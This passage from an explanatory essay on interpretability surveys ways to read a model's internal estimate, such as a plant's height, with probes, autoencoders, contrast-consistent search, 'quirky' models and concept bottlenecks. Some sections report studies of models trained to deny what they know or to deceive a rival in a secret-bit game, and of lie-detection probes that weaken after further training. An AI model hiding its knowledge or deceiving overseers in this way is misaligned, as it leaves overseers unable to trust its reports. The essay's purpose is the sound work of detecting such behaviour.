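In practice the reconstructor is not sensitive enough for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but individual results were noisy. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) directly compared original descriptions with rival ones, using one released autoencoder. When the rival came from a different conversation, the original gave the better reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same description with one claim falsified, the original did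 better only 60% of the time. With 35 such pairs and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to tell from guessing. Changing one height in a description is the same kind of edit. The test assumes that the verbalizer's own description is true, but some of the claims that Denamganaï altered may already have been false, which would pull the score towards 50%.

Šekrst and Geld think the problem is one of principle. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, but a false description can do that as well as a true one. They contrast reconstruction with intervention, where the test doesn't depend on the explanation.

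An autoencoder can be used for intervention as well, and this may turn out to be its most useful feature for studying height. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's state after the first line of a couplet, which suggested that Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and the related words to match, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's real activations. About half the time, Claude ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and Claude gave odd numbers more often. (That result depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not easily reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.)

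Someone could use the same method to get a candidate direction for height without measuring any plants, by changing "2 m" to "4 m" in a description. But the edit wouldn't set the height to 4 m, because the researchers rescaled the difference to a strength they chose. The number in the text therefore affects the direction of the push but not its size. When they instead replaced Claude's activations with the rebuilt ones, Claude's rhyme stayed the same.

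### Asking the model instead

Simply asking the model "how tall is this plant?" is cheaper than any decoder, so a decoder needs to offer something that asking does not. When the model has no reason to hide the answer, asking often works better. In Karvonen and colleagues' test with invented biographies, the open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, while the decoder managed about 14%. (The models' knowledge was patchy, since they did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes or a no.)

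Decoders have the advantage when a model withholds what it has learned. Karvonen and colleagues tested some models that had learned the user's gender and had also learned to deny knowing it. A decoder trained only on LatentQA's questions identified the gender up to 91% of the time, but 65% of the time in another training setting.

Models are much worse at reporting how they reach an answer than at reporting facts. In Belinda Li and colleagues' third task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in 0.4% of cases, although the researchers had balanced the cases so that the answer changed in about half. It got the whole prediction right in 30% of cases before training and 63% after. Karvonen and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Jack Lindsey, who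 found that language models can sometimes notice when a researcher has pushed their activations towards a concept and name the concept. Models evidently have some ability to report on their own processing, and training can improve it, but these tests involved small models or words, and none involved a measurement.

The best reason to use a decoder for the oak is that a model may work out a height only after someone asks for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the same argument about a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They speculate that a verbalizer, which sees only one activation vector, is less able to draw new conclusions.

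Decoders work better, however, when they are given more activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.3 out of 5 with the activations of the last token and 2.1 with those of the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when it was asked the same question with the full text. But activations from 50 tokens also give a decoder more material for working out an answer that the target model never reached. For a height, it would be safer to use only the activations at the token where the model writes "bush", and to accept that the decoder will be wrong more often.

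## Is the value read out the model's own estimate, the truth, or what a person would say?

Suppose a plant is 4 m tall, people who see its photograph typically guess 5 m, and the model says 3 m when asked. A probe on the model's activations might give any of these heights, and each would suggest a different explanation for why the model called the plant a bush. A reading of 3 m suggests that the model misjudged the height. A reading of 4 m suggests that it judged the height correctly but stated a different one. A reading of 5 m might only mean that the model has worked out what people would say, which helps it predict what they write.

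In most photographs the three heights are close together, so the training data don't determine which one a probe will read out. Suppose one activation holds the model's own estimate and another holds the height it expects people to give, and the two are equal in every training photograph. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then fit equally well. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it produces the last pair. For the plant above, that probe reads 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4 m, which is the true height, although neither activation holds 4 m.

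If the network stored people's expected guess at twice the scale, so that 5 m appeared as 10, ridge regression would choose the weights 0.2 and 0.4, and the reading would be 4.6 m. The probe gives more weight to whichever value varies more in the activations, which may not be the model's own estimate.

### Tape measures, guesses and the model's own words

A probe learns to predict the labels it is trained on. A researcher could label each photograph with the measured height, people's guesses of the height, or the height the model states.

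A linear probe trained on measured heights learns to correct the model's mistakes. Suppose the model underestimates plants with several stems by 1 m, and its activations also show whether a plant has several stems. The probe will then add the missing metre, and read 4 m for a plant that the model estimates at 3 m. This correction brings the reading closer to the plant's true height but further from the model's own estimate. Similarly, a probe trained on people's guesses would learn to reproduce people's mistakes.

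The heights a model states, which Heinzerling and Inui's method would use as labels, seem the best choice for explaining an answer. But if the model has learned to agree with its users, its statements may differ from its estimates, and the probe would learn to predict the statements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what we think it knows. Using only plants on which all the labels agree doesn't help either, because we couldn't tell which label the probe had learned to predict.

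### Translating the model or simulating a person

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the general form of this problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that a model has but may not state. They imagine training a "reporter" to answer questions about what a model knows, using questions whose answers people can check. One possible reporter, the direct translator, reports what the model knows. Another, the human simulator, reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. The two do equally well in training. Their answers differ on questions that people get wrong, but people can't supply the right labels for those questions.

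Height is an easier case than the ones they worried about, because someone can usually measure it. But a human simulator is harder to notice when it reports quantities. Suppose plant heights have a standard deviation of 2 m and people's guesses are typically off by 0.5 m. A probe that reproduced the guesses perfectly would have an $R^2$ of 1 − 0.5²/2² ≈ 0.94 against the true heights. Most researchers would be pleased with that score, but they could learn almost nothing from it about whether the probe was reading the model's own estimate, the true height or what a person would guess.

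### Searching by shape

It may be possible to avoid labels altogether. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Kaarel Hänni describes a method for finding a concept by its "shape", meaning the relations it should satisfy. The researcher turns each relation into a penalty for violating it, then searches the activations for a variable with a low total penalty. To find a model's preferences, for instance, she might require that if the model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

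An ordinary regression probe is a special case in which each measured plant adds one relation (for example, that the reading for this photograph must be 4 m). Hänni suggests that a concept is probably natural for the model if a few general relations are enough to find it. A researcher who uses too many relations may assume something false about how the model thinks and find nothing, and one who uses too few may find something other than the concept that fits equally well. The post proposes many experiments, but the team had not yet run the new ones.

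Its main example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed to find whether a model takes a statement to be true. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$), and recorded the activations for both. A probe turns each set of activations into a probability $p$ that the answer is true. Training minimises

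$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could make the first zero by always outputting 0.5. For the question "Is the oak over 2 m tall?", the loss is 0.01 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 if both are 0.5. The researchers also subtracted the average "Yes" activations from each "Yes" example's activations, and did the same for "No", so that the probe wouldn't just detect the last word.

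On average across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers was correct 83.7% of the time. CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers scored it whichever way round was more accurate, which gave it a small advantage.

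Burns and colleagues also tried to separate a model's knowledge from its answers by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most of the models answered about as well as before, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is only weak evidence that the model had knowledge its false answers didn't reflect, because correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. The unfamiliar format may have confused the model.

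### Banana, shed and Alice

The main objection to CCS is that its relations also hold for things other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. A probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" version and $1-h$ for the "No" version has zero penalty, because the two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. Something other than the penalty therefore has to make training pick out truth. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear probe could express it.

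Their experiments suggest that training finds whichever feature stands out most. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In many runs, CCS perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

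A more realistic version added that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't give her opinion of the new text. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given about companies, while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer. The CCS result is close to a human simulator, and a probe for height could similarly pick up Alice's opinion if the prompt said "Alice thinks the oak is 5 m tall".

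Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few variables that behave like truth, so someone could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because they expect that tracking the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, each of which may be consistent, helps a model predict internet text. Nobody knows how many such variables a real model contains, but their doubt seems reasonable, since even one popular misconception could produce a variable that is plausibly mistaken for truth.

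### Do heights obey stricter rules than truth values?

Searching by shape might work better for heights than for truth values, because heights follow more rules. What follows is an argument, not an experimental result.

The negation constraint links each statement only to its opposite, so $2^{100}$ different sets of yes-or-no answers to 100 unrelated questions satisfy it. It also doesn't determine how extreme the probabilities are. Hänni observes that stretching all the probabilities symmetrically about one half, which turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.9 and 0.1, keeps each pair's sum at 1.

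Order leaves the scale of heights loose as well, because squaring every height keeps them in the same order. Additivity is much stricter. Suppose a probe's reading is some increasing function $f$ of height, and that when one object stands on another,

$$f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).$$

Then $f(2) = 2f(1)$, $f(1) = 2f(0.5)$, and so on for every fraction, so $f(h) = f(1) \times h$. This constraint, which is stronger than any that negation provides, makes the reading proportional to height, so one fence post of known height is enough to convert it to metres.

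That argument assumes that the reading depends on height. If we give every object an arbitrary number, and give each stack the sum of the numbers for its parts, additivity holds perfectly. The proof about CCS therefore also applies here. Weight and price also add up when someone puts a potted tree on a table. Hänni notes the same difficulty in searching for the value a model places on a lottery, because the rule used there holds for the average of any random quantity.

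More rules can exclude some of these rivals. For example, when two objects stand side by side, their combined height is that of the taller one, while their weights and prices still add. A rule about units can exclude a variable that only holds the number in the text. Rewriting "3 m" as "9.8 feet" would change that variable from 3 to 9.8, but the height would stay the same.

People's guesses at the same height can still pass all these tests. Additivity would rule them out only if their percentage error changed with height. For example, people might guess 2.1 m for 2 m objects and 4.6 m for 4 m objects. Additivity would then require a stack of two 2 m objects to be 4.2 m tall, but people would guess 4.6 m. An imprecise probe could easily miss that difference. The rules may help to distinguish height from weight, but distinguishing the model's estimate of height from a person's requires examples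 on which the two disagree.

### Models that answer wrongly when Bob asks

Researchers can create such disagreements on purpose. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" did. In Bob's prompts, for example, a model would accept a sum whose first digit was one too high. In the task closest to height, the models judged whether a city had more than 30,000 people, and Bob's answer depended on whether the city was in one of the ten most populous countries.

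The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer agree, and tested them on Bob's. They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth a probe recovered,

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}},$$

where all the scores are AUROCs, the floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89%. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered about three-quarters.

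(The population task had to be left out of that harder test. Its easy questions concerned the largest cities, all of which have more than 30,000 people, so the correct answer was always "yes". A test that asks whether plants are over 4 m would have the same flaw if the easy plants were all redwoods.)

Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe has nearly reached its best performance on Alice's prompts. They also used Alice's easy questions to fit the normal pattern of probe readings across all layers, then looked for prompts that departed from it. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without needing any examples of wrong answers.

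Their results partly support CCS. Its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, and their performance on Alice's prompts predicted their performance on Bob's well. But CCS recovered only 54% of the gap on the hard questions, and this fell to 15% when the researchers trained it on all the prompts without labels, as its inventors intended.

The same design would suit height. A researcher could train a model to understate heights by a quarter when Bob asks, fit a probe on photographs that Alice asks about, and check whether the probe outputs 4 m or 3 m when Bob asks about a 4 m plant. An output of 4 m would still show only that the estimate survives one kind of training. In these models, the wrong answers came from further training of an already trained model, which may have left the middle layers mostly unchanged.

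### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

A probe can also switch almost completely to the wrong candidate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival. A code that changes on every trial turns the bit into a letter, so a probe can't succeed by reading the letter.

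After training with rewards, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave every rival the wrong answer. At the last layer, a probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 there.

On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are the same, so probes for the two are trained on identical labels. Jayabahu calls this ambiguity "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of $a$ for the truth has an AUROC of $1 - a$ for the required answer. The first probe ranked the required answers almost perfectly, which made it nearly useless as a truth detector.

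This bears on recent attempts to catch models lying. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes detected strategic deception with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In 2026, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that the average score of such probes on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after the models were trained further. One possible explanation for a score below 0.5 is that a model has learned to hide the truth. The game offers another, although Jayabahu doesn't claim that it accounts for those results.

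Testing a probe on more ally conversations would not reveal the problem. With one version of the prompt, two probes of Llama 3.1 8B both scored 100% on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. When there are only two possible answers, an AUROC as low as 0.080 is an obvious sign of a problem. A height probe that followed people's guesses would show no such sign, because guesses and true heights rise together.

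The remedy is to train on cases where the candidates differ. Lennart Bürger and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that adding negated statements to the training data separated a general direction for truth from one that also depended on whether a sentence was negated. In the game, however, the better probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the mixture may not explain all of the improvement. This training also requires correctly labelled conversations in which the model lies, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has caught lying won't have any.

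The probe may instead have scored perfectly by reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu therefore made Gemma work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance on the inferred bit up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. Working out the bit is more like estimating a height from a photograph than copying it is. But none of the models in this version reliably deceived rivals, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the main result for an inferred value.

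As with birth years in Llama 2, the direction that gave the better readings gave less control over the answer. A Gemma model had been told to deceive rivals. When the bit was 1, pushing the model's activations along the better probe's direction varied its rate of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, depending on the push. Pushing along the ally-trained probe's direction varied the rate between 16% and 93%. Jayabahu acknowledges that the pushes may simply have made the model favour one answer.

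### False captions and misleading photographs

A false caption would separate the model's own estimate of a height from the truth and from what a person would say, without any retraining. In Shu and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers mostly followed false sizes, but answers alone can't show whether the model's estimate changed too. Suppose a probe reads 3 m from a photograph of an oak, and a researcher adds the caption "This oak is 5 m tall". If the reading stays at 3 m while the answer becomes 5 m, the model has probably repeated the caption without accepting it. If both become 5 m, the model may have accepted the caption, or the probe may only be reading the number in the text. Changing the caption to "The house behind the oak is 5 m tall" would help distinguish these two explanations, because a good probe for the oak's height shouldn't then jump to 5 m.

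Photographs can mislead too. A small plant close to the camera may look as tall as a distant tree, so people overestimate its height. Their guesses then differ from the measured height but may still match the model's estimate, because the same cues may fool the model. If both estimate 5 m, a reading of 5 m could be either the model's own estimate or what a person would say. The most useful photographs are those where people and the model disagree, and a researcher could find them by asking both for the height first.

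With a few hundred such photographs, she could fit the probe's reading $r$ to all three known heights at once:

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h_{\text{true}} + \beta_2 h_{\text{people}} + \beta_3 h_{\text{stated}}.$$

If $\beta_2$ were near 1 and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_3$ near 0, the probe would be tracking people's guesses. Ordinary photographs would leave these weights as uncertain as the probe's own, so the test needs photographs in which the three heights vary separately. If none of the three heights predicted the reading well, the probe might have found an estimate that the model never states, or it might just be noisy. Repeating the test with slightly different photographs of the same plants would help tell these apart, because noise should change more between photographs than a settled estimate would.

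## Once the belief is found, does it explain the answer, and could one do without it?

Suppose a researcher has found a model's own estimate of a plant's height and can set it to any value. An invented model shows what she could then explain. It gives each plant a score for "tree",

$$s = 2(h - 3) + 0.1(d - 15),$$

where $h$ is the height it believes, in metres, and $d$ is the trunk diameter it believes, in centimetres. The logistic function turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and the model answers "tree" when $p$ is above one half, which means a score above 0.

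Suppose the model believes that a leather oak is 2.5 m tall with a 10 cm trunk. The score is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, the probability of "tree" is 0.18, and the model answers "bush". When the researcher changes the believed height to 4 m and keeps the trunk the same, the score rises to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82. The answer changes from "bush" to "tree" at 3.25 m. She can report that the model believed the oak was 2.5 m tall, and would have called it a tree if it had believed it was over 3.25 m tall with the same trunk.

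This is a good explanation, but only of one answer. For an oak with a 20 cm trunk, the answer would flip at 2.75 m. Someone who wanted the model's general rule would have to repeat the experiment on many plants.

### When the edit also thickens the trunk

The researcher's edit may change more than she intends. For example, setting the model's believed height to 4 m might also raise its believed trunk diameter to 16 cm.

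| What the edit changes | Height | Trunk | Score | Probability of "tree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 m | 10 cm | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Height only | 4 m | 10 cm | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Height and trunk | 4 m | 16 cm | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| Trunk only | 2.5 m | 16 cm | −0.9 | 0.29 |

If she thinks she changed only the height, she will attribute the whole 3.6 rise in the score to height, although 0.6 of it comes from the trunk. The mistake is small because this model relies mostly on height. If a model used only the trunk term, $0.1(d - 15)$, the same edit would raise its score from −0.5 to 0.1 and change its answer from "bush" to "tree". She would then wrongly conclude that height had decided the answer.

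She can correct for this if she can read both values after each edit. Suppose a second edit, aimed at the trunk, adds 6 cm to the trunk and 0.3 m to the height, and raises the score by 1.2. If $a$ is the effect of a metre of height and $b$ the effect of a centimetre of trunk, the two edits give

$$1.5a + 6b = 3.6, \qquad 0.3a + 6b = 1.2,$$

so $a = 2$ and $b = 0.1$, as in the formula. Neither edit was clean, but together they give the right answer.

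That correction assumes the two effects add up. If height instead counted for a quarter as much when a plant has several stems, the oak would have to reach 4 m before the answer changed, and no single number would describe how much height matters to the model. The probabilities don't add up even when the scores do, so thickening the trunk raises the probability by 11 points if the researcher does it first, but by 7 if she raises the height first.

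Context can change either the belief or the rule. Suppose an earlier mention of Christmas trees raises the probability for the oak from 0.18 to 0.38. The mention may have raised the believed height from 2.5 to 3 m or lowered the 3 in the formula to 2.5. Both changes give a score of −0.5. If the researcher then sets the height to 4 m, the probability will be 0.82 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

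### Separating the attributes of one city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, measured how well researchers can change one attribute of a thing without changing the others. In one example, Llama 2 7B reads "Paris is in the continent of" while researchers replace its values along the directions for continent with Tokyo's. The answer should become "Asia". If they make the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French". Sun and colleagues later used the same prompts and the same kind of score to test HyperDAS.

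Ordinary DAS trains only to change the intended attribute. The directions it found for continent also changed a city's time zone 62% of the time. When Huang and colleagues also trained it to leave the other attributes unchanged, the average score rose from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompts and from 56.5% to 60.1% on new cities, people and objects. Copying all the activations at the chosen place scored about 40%.

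Some pairs stayed entangled even after this training, notably latitude with longitude and country with language. All five methods that used labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause is probably the model rather than the methods. Latitude and longitude are both numbers about the same city, and they stayed entangled despite being only weakly correlated. The oak's height and trunk diameter are both numbers about the same plant and are strongly correlated, so they may be hard to separate too.

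The attribute closest to height was the "size" of physical objects, a choice between millimetres, centimetres, metres and kilometres. On objects left out of training, the combined method changed the size as intended 19.5% of the time and left the other attributes alone 88.5% of the time. A linear probe at the same layer read the size correctly for 86% of unseen objects, so the information was there, but swaps gave little control over it. Averaging the two scores can hide this, because a method that does almost nothing leaves the other attributes alone. Latents from a sparse autoencoder changed the size only 3% of the time, but still averaged 49%.

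RAVEL requires a swap to change one attribute and leave the others as they were. A swap that moved Paris to Japan but left it in Europe would get full marks, even though the country determines the continent. This strictness is mostly right for an explanation that varies one feature. It makes sense to ask what the model would call an oak 4 m tall with a 10 cm trunk, because such oaks are ordinary. But no 40 m oak has a 10 cm trunk, so the model's answer about one would explain very little.

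### Using slopes instead of new values

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method from Kim and colleagues, measures the slope of a class's score along a concept's direction for each image in that class. The result is the share of images with a positive slope, which should be about 0.5 for a random direction.

In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2019) adapted TCAV from yes-or-no concepts to measurements. They trained a network that spotted tumours in small images of lymph node tissue with 92% accuracy. In 300 images of breast tissue where other researchers had outlined the cell nuclei, they then measured six properties, such as the nuclei's average area and texture. For each property, they used ordinary least squares to find the direction in the network's activations along which it increased. Four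 of the six, including area, had a significant effect on the network's output. The strongest was a texture measure called correlation, and moving the activations along its direction usually pushed the network towards "no tumour" (a TCAV score of 0.1).

The share of positive slopes doesn't show how steep they are. In the invented model, "tree" becomes more likely with either a taller plant or a thicker trunk, so both features get a TCAV score of 1. Graziani and colleagues proposed an alternative,

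$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}},$$

where $R^2$ shows how well the direction fits the measurements, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the slopes. This doesn't help with the invented model. Its slopes are $2p(1-p)$ for height and $0.1p(1-p)$ for the trunk, so $\hat{\mu}/\hat{\sigma}$ is the same for both. If the regressions fit equally well, the two features tie again.

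$R^2$ is the more useful part of the formula because it gives less weight to directions that don't track the measurement. One of the six properties, the Euler coefficient, had such an unstable fit that its direction may have been random. TCAV's significance test gave this direction a p-value of 0.01, right at the researchers' threshold, while the test on $Br$ gave 1.0.

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which is mainly about deliberate attacks on concept-based tools, describes a version of TCAV that averages the slopes themselves. That would separate height from trunk, but the result depends on the units. The score rises by 2 per metre of height and by 0.1 per centimetre of trunk, which is 10 per metre. To compare the slopes fairly, one has to multiply each by the standard deviation of its feature. If that is 2 m for height and 10 cm for trunk, the products are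 4 and 1.

Slopes are also unreliable for predicting large changes. For the invented oak, the probability rises by 0.30 per metre at its starting height. Extending that line gives a probability of 0.63 at 4 m instead of the true 0.82, and puts the flip at about 3.6 m instead of 3.25 m. Using the slope of the score would fix this here because the invented score is a straight line, but a real network's score may not be.

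There are two more reasons to doubt these methods. First, Graziani and colleagues used ordinary least squares, and the directions found by that method had no useful effect on the answer in Emneby and colleagues' experiment with birth years. Second, an ordinary network may not represent the concepts very well. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) used linear probes to read ten graded signs of arthritis, such as how narrow the joint space is, from a network that grades knee X-rays. The readings had an average correlation of 0.72 with radiologists' scores, compared with 0.84 for a network trained to predict those signs.

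### Showing the model a taller plant

One alternative to finding the belief is to leave the inside of the model alone and edit what it sees.

Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for a network of the same design trained and tested on the original photographs. The researchers did not need to read the first network's activations to conclude that it relied on backgrounds.

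Editing works well for bird images because an editor can replace the background without altering the bird. Height is less convenient to edit, but a program could draw the same oak at 20 heights between 1 and 8 m, always beside the same fence post, and record where the model's answer flips. Suppose the invented model takes a 4 m oak to be 2.5 m tall. If it makes the same proportional error at every height and still believes the trunk is 10 cm thick, its answer will flip when it believes the oak is 3.25 m tall, which corresponds to a drawn height of 3.25/0.625 = 5.2 m.

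"The model would have called this plant a tree if it had been over 5.2 m tall" is a correct explanation and is enough to predict the model's answers to similar pictures. But we can't tell from it whether the model misjudged the height or used an odd rule, which is why we want to know the belief. So McCluskey's premise seems too strong for predicting answers, though about right for finding what went wrong.

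Even to find what went wrong, the researcher could first ask the model how tall each drawn oak is. If it gives 2.5 m for the 4 m oak and 3.25 m for the oak at which its answer changes between "bush" and "tree", she has separated its error in perceiving height from its rule for choosing the word, without examining its internals. This works only if the height the model gives is the one it used to make that choice.

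The main drawback of editing a photograph is that it's hard to be sure what the edit changed. In Meivar and colleagues' tests, enlarging an object in a photograph didn't change the typical size estimate of any of 12 models. If a researcher enlarges an oak and the model still answers "bush", the answer may not depend on height, or the edit may not have changed the model's estimate of the height.

When the input states the feature, someone can test the model by changing the stated value, such as the height in "the oak is 3 m tall" or the income on a loan application. Finding the belief matters for features that the model has to infer.

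### Building a model that states the height first

One can also design the model so that nobody has to search for the belief. The invented model is an example, because everything it uses about a plant passes through two labelled numbers. Koh and colleagues call such a network a concept bottleneck model. They built theirs by shrinking one layer to a single unit per concept and training each unit to match people's labels. The later layers take only those units as input. A person can read a unit to find out what the model believes, and can overwrite it to see how the answer changes.

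This lost little accuracy in their tests. On knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis, the typical error was 0.42 for the best bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. In identifying 200 species of bird, the bottleneck models were wrong 20 to 24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Replacing the model's values for two of the ten stated signs with a radiologist's reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Those signs are graded, so this comes closer than anything else to setting the oak's height to 4 m and getting a sensible change in the answer.

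A stated value may still mean something other than its label. Suppose leaf shape helps to tell trees from bushes, but the bottleneck has no unit for leaves. Training on the final answer may teach the model to add 25 cm to the stated height of plants with tree-like leaves, which raises the score by 0.5. If heights have a standard deviation of 2 m, this lowers the $R^2$ of the stated heights by at most 0.016, and probably nobody would notice. Researchers call this leakage. Koh and colleagues saw a related problem in a model trained with too little weight on the concept labels. Overwriting its stated values with the true ones made its grades slightly worse.

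One defence is to train the second half of the network on true values, so that it never learns to use anything extra. The version trained this way had a 24% error rate on birds. Another defence is to restrict each concept to yes or no, as in some of the work reviewed in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). For height, that would mean rounding to broad ranges, which would leave less room for hidden information but lose detail.

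Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, raises the more basic objection that the learned concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This finding depends on methods for interpreting trained networks, which have their own problems, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a unit represents the concept it is named after.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual way to overwrite a concept's value, which is to treat every concept as yes or no and set its unit to the 5th or 95th percentile of that unit's values. For height, this would allow only "short" or "tall". And if a model has underestimated both height and trunk, correcting one leaves the other wrong. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes models that learn how concepts vary together, so that correcting one can adjust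 the rest. That should give better answers, but to explain the effect of height alone, one would have to switch the adjustment off.

The newest version gets its concepts from an existing network. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an image classifier. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named each latent by comparing ten images that activated it with ten that didn't, then marked the named concepts as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. The researchers trained a new layer to predict these labels and a simple classifier to turn its predictions into an answer. They kept explanations short by requiring that, on average, five concepts account for at least 95% of the contributions to a class's score.

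| Task | Original network | New method | Best earlier bottleneck | Cost of naming and labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% | $44 |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% | $12 |
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% | $424 |

In one case, the new model misdiagnosed a skin lesion because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. This is the kind of explanation McCluskey wanted, for a concept that is either present or absent.

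Leakage remains, as De Santis and colleagues showed by replacing the concepts with random words on the bird task. With three to five concepts per answer, the real concepts did better, but with ten or more, the random words did about as well. The MIT News article *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* quotes De Santis acknowledging that uninterpretable models still outperform theirs.

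This method still requires the search, since it begins by looking for concepts in the original network. It also explains the new network rather than the original, and the two may give different answers. De Santis and colleagues note that the step from image to concept is still a black box, so one could read "2.5 m" from a bottleneck model without knowing how it computed that number.

In pathology, where doctors agree on which structures matter, curating labels for them may be worth the effort. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes the benefit as explanations that clinicians can audit directly. A general model has no fixed list of relevant concepts. Its developers could have it write down an estimated height before it answers "bush" or "tree", but information about the leaves could still reach the answer by another route. Koh and colleagues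 call such a route a side channel, and warn that it prevents anyone from cleanly changing a single concept.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

EU law already gives some people a right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

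The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

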